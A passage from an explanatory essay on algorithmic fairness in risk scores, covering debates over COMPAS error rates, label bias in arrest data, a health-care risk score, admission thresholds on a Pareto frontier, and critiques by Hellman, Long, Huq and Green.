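Corbett-Davies and Goel replied that a gap in false positive rates does not necessarily mean that the scores are less informative about one group. They measured informativeness by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the Broward data, the AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the tool was no less informative about Black defendants,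 even though their false positive rate was higher.

They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants worse by merging low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger groups and giving everyone in a group its average score. With the threshold at 25%, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the white rate only when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than chance. Merging lowered the rate because about 21% of Black defendants were rearrested for violence, which is below the threshold, so averaging moved people below it too. If the average had been above the threshold, merging would eventually have raised the false positive rate.

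The same trick works in the invented example. Suppose a score of 25% is assigned to 32 people in group A whose risk is 40% and 32 whose risk is 10%. The scores remain calibrated, the court releases all 64 people, and group A's false positive rate falls to about 14%. The group's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.62 (counting ties as half).

This refutes the idea that error rates measure how much a designer knows, but it doesn't show that designers would throw information away, because they could reach parity with less loss by using race-specific thresholds. Better data can also reduce that loss, and perfect prediction would eliminate it. A parity requirement may therefore give designers a real incentive to improve their data, but a regulator could create that incentive more directly by checking accuracy. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, raise the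 more general problem that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

In 2023, Lazar and Stone offered a version of the concern that is easier to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Under this standard, the redlining bank would be unfair but the Broward model would not, at least if AUC is a good enough measure of accuracy.

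### Unequal errors as a warning sign

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives a more cautious defence in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is usually about how to act. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She treats a difference in this ratio between groups as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is compounding an earlier injustice, though not as unfair in itself. Babic and Johnson King used the same ratio in 2025 as initial evidence that a decision maker does not care equally about each group.

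Inframarginality also affects the ratio of wrongful detentions to wrongful releases. In the invented example, the court uses perfect risk estimates and the same threshold for everyone, yet the ratio is six to one in A (30 wrongly detained, 5 wrongly released) and 1.5 to one in B (12 and 8). This difference makes the court seem far more willing to make mistakes at A's expense. Unequal ratios are so common that finding them proves little until someone investigates the cause.

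Tests of demographic parity have the same weakness. American employers and software designers often use the "four-fifths rule", which flags a process if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The invented court fails this test because it releases 50% of A and 80% of B, a ratio of 63%. The 1.5% diabetes threshold passes, with selection rates of 69% and 81%, a ratio of 85%, although both processes apply one threshold to accurate scores. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) warn that the test often flags the wrong practices and misses others, and that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

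Hellman's point about earlier injustice is harder to answer. Even a perfectly accurate score can pass on the effects of past discrimination, and nobody checking the data would find anything wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel agreed that past social and economic discrimination produces differences in reoffending, but denied that altering the scores would lead to better policy. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the remedy, and even there they are closer than they appear. Hellman recommends making algorithms more accurate rather than forcing error rates to match, and argues that the law often allows designers to use race and sex to do so. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, and a model that included race could account for this.

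### The innocent defendant's complaint

Under a single threshold, innocent people in the higher-risk group are more likely to go to jail than innocent people in the other group. This looks unfair, and is probably the main reason ProPublica's finding troubled so many readers.

Long argues that the complaint is based on a mistake about the risk each person bears, and gives the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and in both sections 80% of the Bs are correct. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 (10%) wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). A student in Section 2 who wrongly gets a B can complain about the mistake, but he has no reason to wish he had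 been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way.

Long builds a general argument from this. A higher false positive rate does not by itself give people a reason to wish they belonged to another group. If a gap in these rates gives nobody that reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair, and if nobody can complain, the gap is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

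The argument works if people would have the same record in either group, just as the student would have written the same paper in either section. A Black defendant may reasonably think that if he had been white, the police would have stopped him less often and his record would be shorter. He then has a reason to wish he belonged to the other group, but his complaint is about policing and the data it produces. Equal false positive rates would be a crude remedy, since they could help Black defendants whose records are accurate and do nothing for some whose records are misleading.

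Long also explains why the complaint is appealing. If officials knew who was innocent and still had to turn some of them away, an equal lottery would be fair and would equalise the share of innocent people who lose out in each group. But a court does not know who is innocent, so it can equalise those shares only by treating people with the same apparent risk differently.

Equalising error rates can also hurt the group it seems to protect. Suppose officials used COMPAS scores to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. More Black defendants who did not need the money would receive it, and equalising false positive rates would require a higher risk threshold for Black defendants. Castro describes a similar case in which officials offer free anger management counselling to high-risk defendants, most of them men. More men than women receive an offer they do not need, but this does not seem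 to wrong anyone. Unequal error rates seem unfair in the bail case partly because detention is a burden and the group that bears more of it is already disadvantaged. Castro concludes that unequal error rates are a useful prompt to check whether a burden falls more heavily on a disadvantaged group, but do not establish unfairness.

Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. When a community has a high rate, many of its harmless members are in jail, and the damage to families and neighbourhoods may grow faster than the number of people detained. Outsiders may also draw harmful conclusions about the group. Each wrongful detention would then do more harm there than elsewhere, which would justify a higher threshold for the community's members. This is compatible with the approach of Corbett-Davies and his co-authors, because it depends on the size of the harm. It would not require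 equal error rates between the groups.

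## Biased data, unequal costs and limited places

The case for a single threshold assumes that scores equal true risk, that costs and benefits are the same for everyone, and that the decision maker can take the better action in every case. These assumptions are often false. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors accept this, and by 2023 they had changed their position to account for it.

### Arrests are not crimes

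A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but its records show only arrests and convictions. *Label bias* is a systematic gap between the outcome that matters and the outcome recorded. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. A calibration check against the same arrest records won't reveal this error.

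As the main remedy, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues suggest predicting arrests for violent crime only. In the United States, Black and Hispanic people make up a much larger share of those arrested for drug crimes than of those who commit them. For violent crime, the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this remedy on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

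| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

This gap is the opposite of the one critics of risk scores usually fear. Suppose a white defendant and a Black defendant each have a 40% chance of committing one robbery. At these arrest rates, the white defendant has about a 14% chance of being arrested for it, and the Black defendant about 8%. Applying a single threshold to predicted arrests would hold them to different standards, and both scores would be far below the true 40% risk.

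Much of the gap comes from differences between places. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders there were Black. In the Nashville area, police made an arrest in 54% of simple assaults, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Predicting arrests for violent crime is therefore probably a better remedy for a tool built and used in one city than for a statewide one. It also does little for crimes that seldom lead to arrest, such as rape. The data cover only incidents with one victim and one offender, and they leave out incidents that police didn't know about, so the true arrest rates are probably lower.

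Researchers can correct for some of this at the level of groups. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate how often each kind of crime leads to arrest in each group, then divides arrests by that rate to estimate crimes. These estimates can help auditors check a tool for bias between groups, but they can't show which individuals offended.

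### When more data makes a score worse

Corbett-Davies and his co-authors generally advise using all the information that improves a model's predictions. Goel later helped to show, in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023), that this advice can fail when the labels are biased. The paper uses the example of a defendant's neighbourhood.

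Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth in another. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, have both been arrested twice, so the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. Suppose also that a person's future number of offences tends to fall halfway between their past number and an average of six. The first person will then commit about five more offences and the second about eight, but police will arrest the first 2.5 times on average and the second only 1.6 times. A model that includes the neighbourhood therefore predicts arrests better but wrongly ranks the first person as the higher risk. Without the neighbourhood, the model gives both people the same score, which is closer to the truth.

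Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors proved a general version for models in which the feature has a linear effect. Designers should leave out a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more recorded crime but less actual crime, or the reverse. If the errors in the records are random noise, more information still helps.

Designers can measure how location relates to recorded crime, but they usually have to guess how it relates to actual crime. The researchers simulated reoffending for 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The same problem can arise with race, so the earlier case for including it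 in a score holds only if race helps predict the outcome itself, and not just how officials record it.

### The health-care case

Some hospitals use a commercial risk score to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the score predicted medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Black patients had worse access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and they were less likely to get a place.

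Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reanalysed the case using artificial records that Obermeyer's team had built to resemble the real ones. The records cover about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients, and the programme had room for 2% of them, or about 1,000 people. The researchers first accepted cost as the outcome to predict, and predicted who would be among the most expensive tenth of patients. Their model did not use race but was still calibrated across races.

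Enrolling the patients most likely to have high costs gave places to 205 Black patients and to 758 people who turned out to have high costs. Requiring equal false negative rates cut these numbers to 113 and 747. Black patients in the data were more likely to have high costs, so the unconstrained rule missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients among them. Equalising the rates therefore meant holding Black patients to a higher threshold.

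Parity had the opposite effect among women aged 25 to 34. Black patients in this group were less likely to have high costs, so equal error rates or equal enrolment rates would have given them more places. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors replied that many other policies would also do this, and that there is no particular reason to choose one that equalises a rate.

They then dropped the assumption that cost measures need. Among patients with the same predicted chance of high costs, Black patients were considerably more likely to have at least five chronic conditions. The calibration check didn't reveal this because it compared predicted costs with actual costs. The comparison of 758 with 747 has the same flaw, since it counts high-cost patients instead of sick ones. The loss of 92 places for Black patients doesn't depend on that measure.

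Obermeyer's team recommended predicting health instead of cost. A hospital that can only train a model to predict cost may do better by giving it fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler and his co-authors trained two models to predict future costs, one using only current health and the other also using past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the simpler model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions.

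Corbett-Davies and his co-authors also questioned whether the programme should go to the sickest patients, because they are not always the ones it helps most. In a rough estimate from a simple regression, the benefit of enrolment had almost no correlation (0.05) with a patient's number of chronic conditions. Ranking people by risk makes sense when the benefit of acting rises with risk, as it does in bail cases, where detaining someone who would have committed a crime prevents that crime. When the benefit doesn't rise with risk, the decision maker should rank people by how much they would gain.

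### Imperfect scores and imperfect judges

None of these remedies fully removes label bias. The authors reply that a court should compare an imperfect algorithm with the available alternatives, which may be equally imperfect people with biases of their own. A judge who reads a defendant's arrest record sees the same biased data that the model uses.

But courts usually give the score to a judge, who still makes the decision. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, collected evidence on how people use these scores. Judges in Cook County, Illinois, departed from the tool's recommendations 85% of the time and released far fewer defendants than recommended. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges tended to override recommendations to release, and detention did not fall significantly for long. In two experiments, a score suggesting higher risk influenced people more when the defendant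 was Black. A score can therefore be more accurate than a judge without improving the judge's decisions, so the relevant comparison is between judges with the score and judges without it.

### Unequal costs

Even perfect scores justify a single threshold only if detention harms all defendants equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel never insisted that it does, as their example of the single parent shows. Aziz Huq, their co-author on the 2017 paper, went much further. In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), he argued that society should judge these algorithms by their long-term effects on *racial stratification*, the entrenched disadvantage of a racial minority. His test is whether detention and policing harm the minority as a whole more than they benefit it.

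Huq shared his co-authors' doubts about false positive rates, partly because jailing a parent can hurt the children whether or not the parent was dangerous. He also accepted a single threshold for serious violent crime, because most of it occurs within racial groups and the harm of a murder or an armed robbery is far greater than any side effects of detention. For minor offences, he thought the wider harm to Black families and neighbourhoods was about as large as the immediate harms and benefits. White communities do not bear a similar burden, so he argued for a higher threshold for Black defendants.

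Huq's distinction between serious and minor crime is hard to derive from costs and benefits. The best threshold is a ratio of cost to benefit, so if wider harm adds a fifth to the cost of detention, the threshold rises by a fifth whatever the crime. It would rise from 25% to 30% for a violent crime, and from 50% to 60% for a crime half as harmful. If the wider harm is large compared with the direct cost of detention, Huq's reasoning therefore supports separate thresholds for violent crime too.

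He recognised two obstacles. Governments collect very little data on the wider harms of detention, and courts would probably strike down thresholds that differ by race. He thought the second was a reason to criticise the legal doctrine, and suggested that thresholds based on social and economic disadvantage might sometimes have much the same effect. He also suspected that officials overestimate the benefits of detention and underestimate its harms, in which case the first step would be to detain fewer people overall.

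Detention can also cause crime. Under immediate utility, each crime prevented before trial is a gain. But Green cites research finding that incarceration makes people more likely to offend later, and that pretrial detention therefore does not reduce future crime. If every ten detentions led to one extra violent crime, the threshold in the invented bail example would rise from 25% to 35%. If detention caused as much crime as it prevented, public safety could not justify it at any threshold.

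In 2023 Corbett-Davies and his co-authors urged policymakers to consider long-term effects, including those on the size of the incarcerated population and, in lending, on the development of communities. In their proofs, however, they assume that a decision about one person does not change another person's outcome, so the proofs do not cover cases where jailing a parent makes a child more likely to end up before the same court.

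### Limited places

A clinic can offer every patient a diabetes test, but a college has a fixed number of places, so admitting one applicant means rejecting another. People also disagree about what a college should aim for. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues studied this with a simulation in which one million applicants competed for 250,000 places.

The imagined admissions committee wanted academically prepared students, as measured by their estimated chance of graduating if admitted, and it wanted more students from a target racial group. Applicants from that group had had fewer educational opportunities and had lower average test scores. Committee members agreed that more of each was better, but disagreed about how much of one to give up for the other.

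A policy is *Pareto dominated* if a feasible alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Policies that are not dominated form the *Pareto frontier*. Committee members can reasonably disagree about which policy on the frontier is best, but for any policy below the frontier, they would all prefer some policy on it.

In a smaller example, a college has 25 places and 100 applicants. Of the 60 applicants from the majority, 30 have a 90% chance of graduating and 30 have a 50% chance. Of the 40 from the target group, 10 have an 80% chance and 30 have a 40% chance.

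| Policy | Target-group students | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Admit those with the best chances | 0 | 22.5 |
| Admit the best 15 from the majority and the best 10 from the target group | 10 | 21.5 |
| Admit the best 14 and the best 11 | 11 | 21.0 |
| Hold a lottery among all applicants (average result) | 10 | 15.5 |

The first three policies are on the frontier. The lottery is strongly dominated because the third policy beats it on both objectives. The second policy admits target-group applicants with an 80% chance of graduating while rejecting majority applicants with a 90% chance. It is the best choice for a committee that values each target-group student as much as an extra 0.2 graduates. A committee that gives no such bonus should choose the first policy, which has one threshold for everyone.

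The authors proved that every efficient policy in this setting sets a threshold for each group, and that these thresholds may differ. The single threshold is therefore a special case of their later view. It is correct when the decision maker has no reason to give extra weight to one group's members.

Their main theorem in this setting concerns three fairness criteria:

- **Counterfactual equalized odds:** among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each group, and it does the same among applicants who would not graduate.
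- **Conditional principal fairness:** the college admits equal shares of each group among applicants who are alike in certain chosen characteristics, in whether they would graduate if admitted, and in whether they would graduate if rejected.
- **Path-specific fairness:** an applicant's chance of admission would be the same if their race had been different and the change had affected them only through chosen routes, such as schooling and then test scores. Counterfactual fairness is the version that includes every route.

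For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that meets one of these criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. In the simulation, path-specific fairness and counterfactual fairness both allow only a lottery.

The theorem does not cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates. With two groups, the college sets two thresholds, but it must also fill its places, so choosing one threshold determines the other. Demographic parity adds one condition, which the college can often satisfy through its choice of the first threshold. Counterfactual equalized odds adds two conditions, and a pair of thresholds that satisfies one almost never satisfies the other.

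Whether demographic parity is efficient depends on what the target group would get without it. The second policy in the table satisfies demographic parity, since it admits a quarter of each group, and it is on the frontier. In the health-care case, Black patients already had more than a proportional share of the places, so parity reduced the number of Black patients enrolled as well as the number of high-cost patients. A third criterion, *counterfactual predictive parity*, requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in each group. The theorem doesn't cover this criterion either, but in the simulation the policy that satisfied it was also dominated.

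The theorem assumes that the committee cares only about its two objectives. If members also valued one of the fairness criteria for its own sake, a policy that met it would be better in that respect and would not be dominated. The authors accept that a procedure can be worth following because it builds trust. "Feasible" also refers only to the number of places, not legality. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, American colleges cannot use explicit racial thresholds, so many of the better policies are now illegal if the target group is defined by race. Colleges may still seek economic or geographic diversity.

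### Who sets the weights

Someone has to decide how much each objective is worth. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes equity as inherently subjective and treats the weight given to each person's outcome as an explicit choice by the planner. Goel and several colleagues have tried asking the public how much each objective is worth.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, give the example of free rides to court. Some people miss court dates because they have no transport, and can be arrested and jailed as a result. The researchers imagined a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents due in court and $10,000 to spend on rides. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produces 730 extra appearances, with about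 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produces 710. The researchers say there is no single correct option, because the best choice depends on how one weighs court appearances against the racial distribution of the rides.

*Learning to be Fair* (2021) reports a poll that gave a representative sample of Americans a similar choice. The vast majority would give more rides to Black clients even if somewhat fewer people avoided jail as a result. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on average, though opinions varied widely within each party. Koenecke and colleagues also found broad support for taking equity into account. Answers depended more on party in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), where online workers, mostly in the US, chose which of two people should receive a benefit such as a stipend.

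These surveys suggest that a formula counting only total benefit leaves out something most people value. They are weaker evidence about bail, because they were about distributing help, and people may answer differently when the question is who goes to jail. Majority support also cannot show that the burden on a minority is fair.

### Green's objection

Green objects to treating criminal justice as a prediction problem. He imagines a tool that predicts perfectly who will reoffend. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. Using it would still send Black people to jail at a higher rate, because past and present discrimination has exposed them to more of the conditions that lead to crime. In his view, using such a tool would punish people for having suffered discrimination and make the result look neutral.

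This problem affects equal error rates as much as calibration. Green says equal error rates express *substantive equality*, which concerns how groups actually fare, yet his perfect tool has equal error rates without making the groups' outcomes any more equal. His example supports Corbett-Davies and his co-authors' claim that no such statistic can show whether a policy is just.

They disagree about reform. Green wants to reduce the use of prison and eventually replace it, and he fears that risk scores will make detention seem scientific and weaken the pressure for larger changes. He points to the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which limited judges' discretion to reduce racial disparities. The act shifted power to prosecutors, and both incarceration and disparities grew. This precedent makes his fear reasonable, but only by analogy. The evidence from Kentucky and Virginia shows that risk tools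 can fail to reduce detention, but not that they prevent other reforms.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reply to this kind of worry by separating the estimate from the decision. A court that sees a 20% risk of violent crime must still decide how to respond, and it could offer rehabilitation instead of jail. Green also wants courts to respond to risk with support, but he doubts they can be relied on to do so. In New Jersey, after police rearrested several released defendants who had faced gun charges, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to change the state's tool so that it would recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk.
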